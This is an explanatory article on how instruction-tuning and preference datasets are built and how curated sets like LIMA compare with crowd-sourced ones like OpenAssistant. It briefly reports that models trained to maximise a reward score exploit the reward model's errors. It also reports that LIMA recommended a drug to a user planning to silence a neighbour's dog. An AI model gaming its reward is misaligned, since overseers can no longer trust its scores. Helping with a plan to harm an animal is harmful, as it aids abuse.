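# Curated and crowd-sourced training data: effects on the style and quality of instruction-tuned language models

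## How instruction and preference data are made

Language models that answer questions and carry out requests usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model on examples of good answers and, often, on people's judgments of which answers are better. This later training uses far less text, which comes from very different sources. In curated data, a small group writes or chooses every example to one standard. In crowd-sourced data, many volunteers or paid workers write examples specifically for training. Community text consists of questions, answers and votes that developers collect from public websites, where people left them for other reasons. In model-written data, also known as synthetic data, an existing language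 model generates the responses.

Researchers disagree about which of these makes the better assistant, partly because datasets from different sources nearly always differ in other ways too, such as size or answer length.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, and a continuation is not always an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example with GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. When a prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, as though the prompt were the first item in a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, produced the story. (The researchers picked the prompts to make the point, though not the outputs.)

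Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. Take the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and the response "Yeast ferments sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas." Training software joins the two into one sequence, with a marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The model then predicts each token from the tokens before it, and a number called the loss measures how far off the predictions are. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve instruction datasets, use a loss that amounts to

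$$L = -\sum_{k \in R} \log P(w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

Here $w_k$ is the token at position $k$, $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to it given all earlier tokens, and $R$ is the set of positions in the response. The sum covers only those positions, so the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts the question about bread, although the question still affects its predictions of the response. If the model gives the response's first word, "Yeast", a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.05, it adds 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total.

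*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for leaving the prompt out of the loss: including it wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. However, the convention is not obviously right. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed counting the prompt tokens too, except for the template markers. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate weights. They trained 525 models, covering 35 combinations of prompt and response weights on each of five base models and three datasets. Leaving the prompt out never gave the highest average score across five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% in relative terms. That figure overstates the advantage, because it compares the best of 35 settings, chosen after seeing the results, with one fixed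 setting. The gain was below 3% in about half of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset.

The loss has no term for whether a response is true or useful, whatever the weights. A greeting, a comma and the name of a gas are all tokens to predict, so training pushes the model to reproduce the manner of the examples as much as their content. Long responses have more influence on the model than short ones because they contribute more tokens.

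### Preference data and the reward model

Labellers can make preference data without writing answers. A labeller reads two or more responses to the same prompt, usually model-generated, and marks which is better. Developers then train a reward model to reproduce those choices. The reward model is a language model with its output layer changed to produce a single score for a prompt and response.

Scores and choices are different things, and something has to connect them. Many preference datasets, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note, assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

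$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1 and the formula yields 0.73, so about 73 of 100 labellers should prefer A. Equal scores yield 0.5, and a difference of 3 yields 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 would also yield 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which gave the scale a fixed point.

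The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response the labeller chose. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss across comparisons.

The formula is an assumption about people that can be checked. Researchers at Anthropic did so in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by counting how often crowd workers had chosen the higher-scoring response at each size of score difference. The counts followed the logistic curve closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments, but the scores were slightly under-confident for one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The formula cannot represent divided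 opinion among labellers. If half of them strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B, the best-fitting score difference is zero, the same as if none of them had a preference.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the instruction-tuned model, because a model trained to maximize the score without such a penalty exploits the reward model's errors. Developers may collect all the comparisons beforehand or keep collecting them as the assistant changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these offline and online learning from human feedback.

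### InstructGPT's contractors

InstructGPT set the pattern for this kind of data collection. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after a four-part screening test. The researchers checked how often a candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how often the candidate's rankings of responses matched their own, with a cutoff of 75% agreement for each. They graded the candidate's written answers to delicate prompts on a scale from 1 to 7, with a cutoff of 6. They also asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers applied the cutoffs loosely, but agreement with them was still nearly a condition of the job. They then wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

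The contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts. They had written 11,295 of those prompts themselves, and OpenAI's customers had submitted the rest. The count somewhat overstates how much the contractors wrote, because the researchers built several training examples from one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens on the contractors' prompts and 88 on the customers'. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts, four-fifths of which came from customers. Four ranked responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so the comparisons outnumber the prompts by about ten to one or more.

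Any two of the contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement on two-way choices, so they still disagreed often. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled only once, which left no other labellers to outvote an odd choice. A second group of labellers, from the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so it is doubtful that screening produced the agreement. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the remaining fifth's.

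Anthropic's team supervised its crowd workers more loosely in the same period. The workers held conversations with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers spot-checked the workers' writing but did not test their judgment, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter checking. The workers produced roughly 160,000 comparisons, on which they and the researchers agreed about 63% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among workers. When the team reviewed its workers, about twenty of them had produced some 80% of the data.

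### Who wrote the text, and who selected it

A dataset can easily be both curated and crowd-sourced, because "curated" mainly describes selection and "crowd-sourced" mainly describes the number of people involved. Wang and colleagues call OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, "manually curated" in their abstract and crowd-sourced in their introduction, and neither description is wrong. It helps to ask separately who wrote the text and who decided what to keep.

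Dolly involved much writing and little selecting. The software company Databricks asked its workforce of about 5,000 to write prompts and responses. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), management turned the work into a game that yielded 15,000 pairs. Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI. It kept the guidelines short so that people would finish the task, and it warns that rigour may have suffered. In OpenAssistant, a crowd did both the writing and the selecting. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report more than 13,500 volunteers, 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. LIMA, the dataset most often cited as an example of curation, consists mostly of posts by strangers on public sites. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, selected these posts using votes,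 automatic rules and their own reading.

Stanford researchers made Alpaca by having OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions with their responses, for less than $500 according to *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*. Some of the selection came later, with the release of Alpaca-Cleaned, a version with the problematic examples removed. In ShareGPT, people wrote the prompts and chatbots such as ChatGPT wrote the replies. Users did the first round of selection by choosing which conversations to post online. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 129 datasets a single label for the main way it was created, and labels ShareGPT "human generated". That label is fair for a survey of prompts, but it would mislead anyone who trains on the responses.

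Unlike Dolly's responses, which people wrote, the responses in preference data usually come from models, and people choose between them. Ziems and colleagues describe methods in which a language model does the choosing instead, judging responses against written principles. This shifts the decisions from many contributors to whoever writes the judge's instructions.

The table gives sizes and average response lengths for some well-known instruction datasets, as Wang and colleagues prepared them. They cut Flan V2 to 100,000 examples to match the others.

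| Dataset | Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Existing research datasets with human-written instructions | 100,000 | 31 |
| Dolly | People, writing from scratch | 15,011 | 91 |
| OpenAssistant | People, writing from scratch | 34,795 | 213 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 |
| ShareGPT | User prompts, replies from various models | 168,864 | 358 |

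Whether a person or a model wrote the responses does not determine their length. OpenAssistant's responses are more than twice as long as Dolly's, although people wrote both. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same number of examples and prompts of nearly identical average length, but the responses in GPT4-Alpaca, which was made with GPT-4, are two and a half times as long. Response length also affects each dataset's share of the training signal in a mixture. ShareGPT has eleven times as many examples as Dolly but about 44 times as many response tokens, even counting only one reply per conversation. A developer who pooled the two and weighted every response token equally would draw about 98% of the training signal from ShareGPT.

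### Style, consistency and quality

Style is how a response says something, as distinct from what it says. It includes length, layout, tone, word choice and sentence form. The answer about bread could also be written this way: "Great question! Two things make dough rise. First, yeast ferments the sugar and releases carbon dioxide. Then the gluten traps the gas. Happy baking!" The chemistry is the same, but a reader would guess that a different author wrote it.

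Style consistency is how similar the responses in a dataset are in style. It might matter because minimizing the training loss leads a model to reproduce the mix of styles in its data. Suppose half of the examples open plainly and half open with "Great question!", and nothing in the prompts indicates which opening to use. The model reaches the lowest loss by giving each opening a probability of one half, so it sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. If all the examples open the same way, the model's answers will too.

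Response quality is how correct and helpful a response is. An answer that wrongly says oxygen makes the dough rise can have every feature of either style and still be worse. Studies measure quality in quite different ways. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on which response their labellers preferred, while Wang and colleagues combined tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with preference judgments from people and GPT-4. A preferred response may still be incorrect. Anthropic's crowd workers often chose responses containing web links that did not work, even though the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

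## A small set written and chosen to one standard

If a model reproduces the styles and mistakes in its training data, a developer might do best to collect few examples, check every one and keep them all in a single voice. LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") is the best-known attempt to show that this works. The name refers to both a dataset of 1,000 examples and the model that Zhou and colleagues made by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on those examples alone. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning. They reasoned that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people (the "superficial alignment hypothesis"). If so, a thousand good examples could be enough.

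### The thousand examples

The researchers took 750 of the examples from public websites, wrote the answers to another 200, and adapted the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | Share of all response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | 15% |
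| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The researchers could rely mostly on rules to select examples from Stack Exchange, a family of 179 question-and-answer sites. They dropped five niche sites and sampled the rest so that large ones, such as the programming site, did not crowd out the others. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own, then the top answer to each if its score from users' votes was at least 10. Answers had to be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and could not use the first person ("I", "my") or refer to other answers ("as mentioned"). The researchers also removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code. Most of these rules make a forum post read more like an assistant's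 reply, and only the vote threshold directly targets the quality of the answer.

wikiHow, a site of heavily moderated how-to articles, needed little filtering. The title became the prompt and the article became the response, with the usual opening "This article" changed to "The following answer".

Reddit was harder to select from. Its users vote for what entertains them, and a sarcastic comment often scores higher than a serious one, so a high score is poor evidence that an answer is helpful. The researchers therefore picked by hand, and for training they took only stories and poems from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people respond to fictional premises. They also took 70 questions from r/AskReddit for testing, but left out the answers, which they considered unreliable.

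The researchers tried to keep one tone across the 200 answers they wrote themselves. Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it. The researchers report, without figures, that this consistent format generally improved the model in preliminary experiments, perhaps because the opening works like an instruction to think step by step. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered these with full or partial refusals that gave reasons.

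Less of LIMA is written in the single tone than its reputation suggests. The researchers wrote a fifth of the answers but only about a tenth of the response text, while wikiHow supplied more than half of the text (somewhat less after training software cut texts at 2,048 tokens). Most of the consistency must therefore come from selecting and lightly editing other people's writing.

The researchers also chose the final version of the model by hand, from between the fifth and tenth pass through the data, using 50 prompts they had set aside. The usual warning sign of overtraining was unreliable because the model's answers improved during training even as it became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text.

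### What the crowd workers preferred

In the main test, crowd workers saw a prompt with two responses, one from LIMA, which was trained on 1,000 examples, and one from another model. They chose the better response or marked neither as significantly better. The 300 prompts were the 70 from r/AskReddit and 230 that a second group of the researchers had written. The other models were Alpaca 65B, which is the same LLaMA base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and four commercial systems: OpenAI's DaVinci003 (the text-davinci-003 that generated Alpaca's data) and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and Anthropic's Claude. All the responses date from April 2023, so the results apply to the commercial systems as they were then.

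Zhou and colleagues emphasised that LIMA's response was equal or preferred 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. *MetaAI*, a critical forum post about the study, objects that these figures combine wins with ties, and lists the wins and losses separately.

| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Neither | Opponent preferred | LIMA equal or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
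| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

The objection is fair. Counted the same way, GPT-4's response was equal or preferred 82% of the time, and a reader who saw both figures would not conclude that the models were close. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 is also less certain than it looks. The gap is nine percentage points, and with one judgment for each of 300 prompts, chance could shift a gap like that by about ten points in either direction. Bard's lead over LIMA is uncertain for the same reason.

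The result against Alpaca 65B is much better evidence for curation. Both models started from the same base, and workers preferred LIMA's responses twice as often, even though Alpaca had 52 times as many training examples. The reason for their preference is less clear, since LIMA's training responses are roughly ten times as long as Alpaca's and people can prefer a response for its length alone.

The crowd workers were fairly consistent. On 50 comparisons that several people judged, the researchers gave each pair of annotators one point for agreeing and half a point when only one of them marked a tie. Crowd workers scored 82% with one another and 81% with the researchers, who scored 78% among themselves. Because of the half points, two people choosing at random among the three options would score about 56%, so these figures are not comparable with the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors.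 GPT-4, given the same instructions, scored 78 to 79% with the human annotators and produced similar rankings. It preferred LIMA's response to its own on 19% of the prompts.

Agreement doesn't establish that the preferred responses were correct, because two people who miss the same error still agree. The researchers told workers to imagine that they had asked the question themselves and to pick the answer that satisfied them better, but didn't ask them to check facts. LIMA could produce errors that a casual reader would miss. In one published sample conversation, it describes the first Moon landing in confident detail but has Buzz Aldrin step out before Neil Armstrong.

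*MetaAI* makes the related complaint that the researchers ran no standard benchmarks with known answers. One commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data and whose answers are sometimes wrong. Another pointed out that the knowledge tests named in the post measure abilities that this kind of training was unlikely to improve. Both replies are reasonable defences of the method, but LIMA's accuracy remains unmeasured.

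The researchers closely read 50 of LIMA's responses themselves, rating half of them excellent and six as failing to meet the prompt's requirements. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set contained an example in a similar format, such as a request for advice or a letter. On 20 prompts with no such counterpart, nine responses were excellent and four failed, a slight drop in quality on a small sample. The test prompts may also have been easier than an outsider's would be, because the researchers who wrote them had been in close contact with those who wrote the training prompts. A footnote in the paper says that the two sets share assumptions as a result.

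LIMA was weaker on safety. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, the model recommended a drug. The researchers didn't test the other systems on these prompts, so it is unclear whether 80% was poor for a model in 2023.

### Which ingredient mattered

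To find out which features of the dataset produced its good result, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and at least 2,000 training examples, because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. They generated five responses to each test prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each response for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

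In the first ablation, a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored 0.5 points higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. This is the study's most direct evidence that selection improves the model, but the ablation removed all the filtering rules at once. The unfiltered set included answers that had low scores, were very short, or began with "I", so the gain could come from better content, a more uniform style, or longer answers.

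The grading makes it even harder to separate style from content. GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to give a response with clear, complete and insightful content a 5 if it was badly organised, and a 6 if it used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Layout could therefore raise a score by a full point, twice the difference the filter made.

In another ablation, training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples gave better results than training on 2,000 from wikiHow. The LIMA paper attributes this to variety, since every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question while Stack Exchange prompts take many forms. It acknowledges that the two sites may differ in other ways. They differ in length, for example, with the wikiHow responses in the LIMA set more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones. The average wikiHow response is so close to the 2,048-token cutoff that many were probably truncated,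 and a model trained on truncated articles could score badly for that reason alone.

The last of these experiments repeatedly doubled the Stack Exchange training set, up to 16 times its original size, and the grades did not improve. This shows only that more examples of the same kind, from the same site, did not raise a helpfulness grade for a small model, though people often take it to mean that more data is useless. Accuracy on particular tasks may respond quite differently, and *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports steady gains as examples accumulate.

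None of the ablations varied consistency of style by itself. A direct test would hold the content of the answers fixed and change only how uniformly they were written. The LIMA researchers set out to build in two properties, diverse prompts and a uniform style, but they report nothing on the effect of uniform style beyond the remark about preliminary experiments.

### Thirty conversations

Each LIMA training example had one question and one answer. The model could still hold a conversation to some extent, but in six of ten live tests it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 multi-turn dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and 20 they edited from Stack Exchange comment threads. After they retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in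 46. The new model did better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

The sample is tiny, but the change is too large to dismiss, and it supports the view that the base model already had the ability and needed only examples of how to use it. Six added examples with formatting requirements seem to have had a similar effect. Before they were added, LIMA could not reliably produce a text with specified sections. Afterwards it wrote a marketing plan under the requested headings, even though no training example was a marketing plan.

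These additions also show a weakness of very small datasets. A whole type of request can easily be missing from 1,000 examples, and someone has to notice the gap and fill it by hand. Zhou and colleagues said the main limitation of their approach was the mental effort of writing such examples and the difficulty of scaling it up. They also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak response.

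### Annotation at Meta and Hugging Face

Commercial developers reached a similar conclusion with larger budgets. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, reports that the researchers started with public instruction data, but much of it lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and paid outside vendors for new ones, with annotators writing both the prompts and the answers. One such answer is a rhyming poem with one line for each of the first ten chemical elements. The researchers reported that results "notably improved" with the first several thousand new examples, and they stopped collecting at 27,540.

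They gave no figures for the improvement. They were building a chat model and considered the public data particularly poor for dialogue, so the new examples may have helped both by suiting that purpose and by being better written. According to the *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024), the developers of 360Zhinao, a Chinese model, also cut their data, from more than 10 million pairs of prompts and answers to hundreds of thousands, while improving its quality.

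Meta's researchers found that examples bought from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. They also compared 180 human-written answers with responses from the model trained on such answers, and the model's were often as good. So they moved effort from writing answers to comparing them, and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

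Meta's researchers observed that even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and that a model trained on their answers learns the whole range, including the worst of it. They argued that people vary less when they choose between two responses. If that is right, careful hiring cannot replace a single standard that someone enforces on the finished text. It also means that Meta's dataset is not curated in LIMA's sense. Many paid writers produced its 27,540 examples, which Meta preferred to millions of examples by others, so it is better evidence for selectivity than for a single voice.

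Meta did not release its examples. The nearest open equivalent is *No Robots*, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2023 and modelled on the demonstrations that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. Skilled human annotators created its 10,000 examples, of which 9,500 are for training and 500 for testing. Nearly half (4,560) are text-generation tasks, 1,240 are open questions, 1,120 are brainstorming tasks, and only 350 involve programming. The licence forbids commercial use.

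The documentation omits who the annotators were and how they worked, so outsiders can't tell what standard they followed. The examples also don't share one voice. In one conversation, the system instruction describes a timid chatbot that stutters, and the annotator wrote stuttering answers with facts about the Library of Alexandria and Coca-Cola. But an assistant needs to adopt a manner on request, and a dataset with perfectly uniform responses would contain no examples of this.

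Hugging Face also warned that models trained on No Robots may score lower than models trained on synthetic data when a language model grades them, because language models give higher scores to output that resembles their own. Developers have since used the dataset mainly as one part of larger training mixtures. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, includes all 9,500 training prompts for variety, but they make up only 1% of the 939,344 prompts in its instruction-tuning mixture.

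### LIMA on other base models

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) still describes it as a recurring finding that small, carefully curated datasets rival or beat large, weakly filtered ones. Studies that retrained other base models on LIMA itself have reported less favorable results.

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA and on two sets of nearly 60,000 examples each, which the developer MosaicML had assembled with benchmark scores in mind. The LIMA models did better when GPT-4 judged open-ended answers to LIMA's own test prompts, but worse on a suite of 34 standard benchmarks. Models trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger sets matched models trained on the full sets on the benchmarks, but did poorly when GPT-4 was the judge. Combining 1,000 of these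 examples with LIMA's 1,000 gave good results on both tests. A small number of examples was enough for either test, and the kind of example determined which one the model did well on.

LIMA has compared poorly with other datasets even on newer, stronger base models. Chatterjee and colleagues' study of loss weights used five such models, with one to eight billion parameters. With the ordinary loss, LIMA produced the lowest benchmark average on all five. On Llama-3-8B it averaged 45.5, against 52.5 for Alpaca-Cleaned and 54.1 for a 150,000-example sample of Tülu-v2, a mixture of public datasets. It trailed the next-worst dataset by between about one point, on Mistral-7B, and nine, on Gemma-2-2B. However, the LIMA models also received far less training. Five passes through LIMA come to about 80 parameter updates, whereas the Alpaca-Cleaned models had about 1,600 and the Tülu-v2 models about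 2,300.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, removed that imbalance by taking 1,000 examples from every dataset. Across ten base models of roughly seven billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, LIMA brought no substantial gains over the model-written datasets Alpaca and UltraChat. Most of the twelve benchmarks have answers that software can check, so the result is little evidence about tone or helpfulness. On three of the models, they also compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 and found no consistent advantage for the larger number. These findings support the original study's claim that a small dataset can be enough, but not its claim that the dataset needs LIMA's kind of care. Improvement depended more on how predictable the training text already was to the base model, and more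 predictable datasets generally helped more.

LIMA's results on conversational tests are mixed. *TACOS* (2025) compares LIMA with 1,000-example subsets that automatic methods picked from Alpaca. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. With Mistral-7B as the base model, LIMA came first at 6.18, but the lowest of the six datasets scored 5.80. With LLaMA2-7B, LIMA scored 3.95, slightly below the best automatic selection at 4.17 and far below the 5.77 that the same selection reached after GPT-4 rewrote it.

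## Conversations written by thousands of volunteers

A small team can check every example, but it writes only the requests it thinks of. LIMA's researchers, for example, had to add multi-turn conversations and formatted documents by hand. Crowd-sourcing helps because thousands of people bring requests that no small group would think of, in languages that no small group speaks, and phrase them in their own way. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a volunteer project covering 65 languages. One contributor asked in Igbo how the Igbo celebrate the new yam festival, and another asked in Persian how many nests the pigeon tower at Meybod has. The best-known crowd projects also published their data under licences that allow commercial use, whereas Meta kept its 27,540 examples private.

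OpenAssistant Conversations is the most ambitious attempt in this line of work to build a general-purpose assistant. Its organisers had to get usable dialogues from more than 13,500 volunteers, many of whom would stay only briefly.

### How a conversation grew

Kilcher and colleagues split the work into single steps because a volunteer who had to write a whole conversation might leave halfway through. One person wrote an opening prompt, another answered it as the assistant, and a third continued as the user. Others rated or ranked the messages written so far. Volunteers could choose a task or let the website pick one, and the website favoured the kinds of contribution that were in short supply.

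Several people could answer the same message, so each conversation branched into a tree. Suppose the opening prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" Two volunteers answer it, and each answer gets a follow-up question, which may also get two answers. Any path from the opening prompt through the tree is a complete conversation, called a thread. Under the settings published with the dataset, a user's message got at most two replies. The target size was nine messages per tree, and the finished trees average 8.4.

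Many volunteers liked writing opening prompts, but answering them often required research, so prompts piled up. Several volunteers reviewed each new prompt, and the site picked at random from those waiting whenever it had room for another conversation tree. Most prompts were never picked, and 52,159 of the dataset's 66,497 trees consist only of an opening prompt. Only 10,968 trees are complete. The usual figure for the dataset's size, 161,443 messages, includes these unanswered prompts, while the complete trees contain 92,365 messages.

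Reviewers produced the dataset's 461,292 ratings. They scored messages on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness, and marked spam, personal information, hate speech and text in the wrong language. The site automatically removed messages that several people had flagged as spam, and human moderators looked at the other flagged messages. To check the moderation, the researchers ran an automatic toxicity detector over about 75,000 messages. Deleted messages had an average obscenity score of 1.97%, against 0.57% for those that stayed. Both scores are low, which suggests moderators deleted many messages for other reasons, such as factual errors or bad grammar.

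Volunteers earned points and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. They earned more for answering as the assistant than for writing a prompt, though a large part of the points for an answer came later, if other volunteers ranked it highly. They lost points for spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports, down-votes and bad labels.

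### Merging the rankings

Volunteers also ranked competing replies to the same message, and they often disagreed. Kilcher and colleagues combined their rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting procedure that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For every pair of replies, software counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these preferences one at a time, starting with the most widely shared, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

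Suppose seven volunteers rank three answers to the bread question. Three choose the order A, B, C; two choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B. Five of the seven put A above B, five put B above C, and four put C above A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The procedure accepts the two larger majorities, A over B and B over C, then drops C over A because it would complete the cycle. The merged ranking is A, B, C.

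Preferences can form a circle only when there are at least three replies. With the published settings of two replies and three rankings, the procedure amounts to a simple majority vote. However, the organisers changed the settings during collection, and some messages got more than two replies.

### The people behind the data

The dataset has messages in 35 languages, but most are in English or Spanish. The project began among English-speaking programmers, and prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community publicised it. The language mix therefore depends more on who heard about the project than on who would use an assistant.

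A small number of heavy contributors wrote a large share of the text. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed volunteers through the project's Discord chat server and received 270 replies, from about 2% of all the volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The researchers acknowledge that the survey favoured active members. It therefore represents the volunteers as a whole poorly, but it may reasonably represent the people who wrote most of the dataset. About 59% of respondents agreed that the messages they had rated or ranked were of high quality, and 11% disagreed.

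### Models trained on the conversations

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned several base models and report that the tuned models consistently beat the originals on standard benchmarks, though their figures are slightly less consistent. Falcon-40B's average score on seven language-understanding tests rose from 72.29 to 74.04, but Pythia-12B's was almost unchanged, going from 60.33 to 60.28.

The choice of threads made more difference. Training only on the top-ranked OpenAssistant threads made Falcon-40B better at chat but did little for its programming. The researchers compared this version with one trained on a mixture of about 88,000 examples, a third of them from OpenAssistant and the rest from sources such as ShareGPT, Dolly, and sets of programming and arithmetic problems. A language model judged the chat answers, and the researchers expressed the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap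 between two ratings gives an expected win rate. The top-ranked version scored 1192 and the mixture version 1053, which means the top-ranked version would win about 69% of the time. The mixture version scored higher on OpenAI Evals, a broad set of tasks, by 0.44 to 0.26, and on HumanEval, a programming test, by 0.13 to 0.09. ChatGPT had a lower chat rating than the top-ranked version, at 1110, but scored 0.72 on HumanEval.

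Users told the project that its models sounded less robotic and more human than commercial ones, and praised their varied creative writing and social media posts. Supporters of training on many people's natural writing would hope for this result, but the remarks are anecdotes from people who chose to try a volunteer project, and the researchers did not run a blind comparison.

Reinforcement learning helped OpenAssistant's models less than it had helped InstructGPT. For a version of LLaMA-30B, it raised the chat rating from 979 to 1068 but lowered the programming score from 0.20 to 0.15, and the other two scores barely changed. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the preference data was the cause. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked replies written by a model. The reward model may have learned little from human-written replies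 about the mistakes that models typically make. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not yet tested it by collecting rankings of their own models' replies.

### Guanaco

The most striking result for crowd-sourced data came from *QLoRA* (2023), a paper from outside the project. It introduced a way to fine-tune large models on a single graphics card by storing the base model's weights at low precision and training a small set of added weights. The researchers used this method to train LLaMA models on eight datasets. From OpenAssistant, they kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a tree, which left 9,209 examples. They named the models trained on these examples Guanaco.

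They tested chat ability with 80 varied prompts. GPT-4 scored the model's answer and ChatGPT's answer to each prompt out of ten, and the chat score is the model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. They tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter models.

| Training data | Examples available | Chat score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
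| OpenAssistant, top-ranked (Guanaco) | 9,209 | 90.4% | 46.4% |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 69.4% | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd comparisons) | 160,800 | 62.5% | 44.6% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 240,670 | 60.5% | 48.1% |
| Chip2 | 210,289 | 59.5% | 41.6% |
| LongForm | 23,700 | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 82,612 | 49.1% | 33.3% |
| FLAN v2 | over 15 million | 47.0% | 51.4% |
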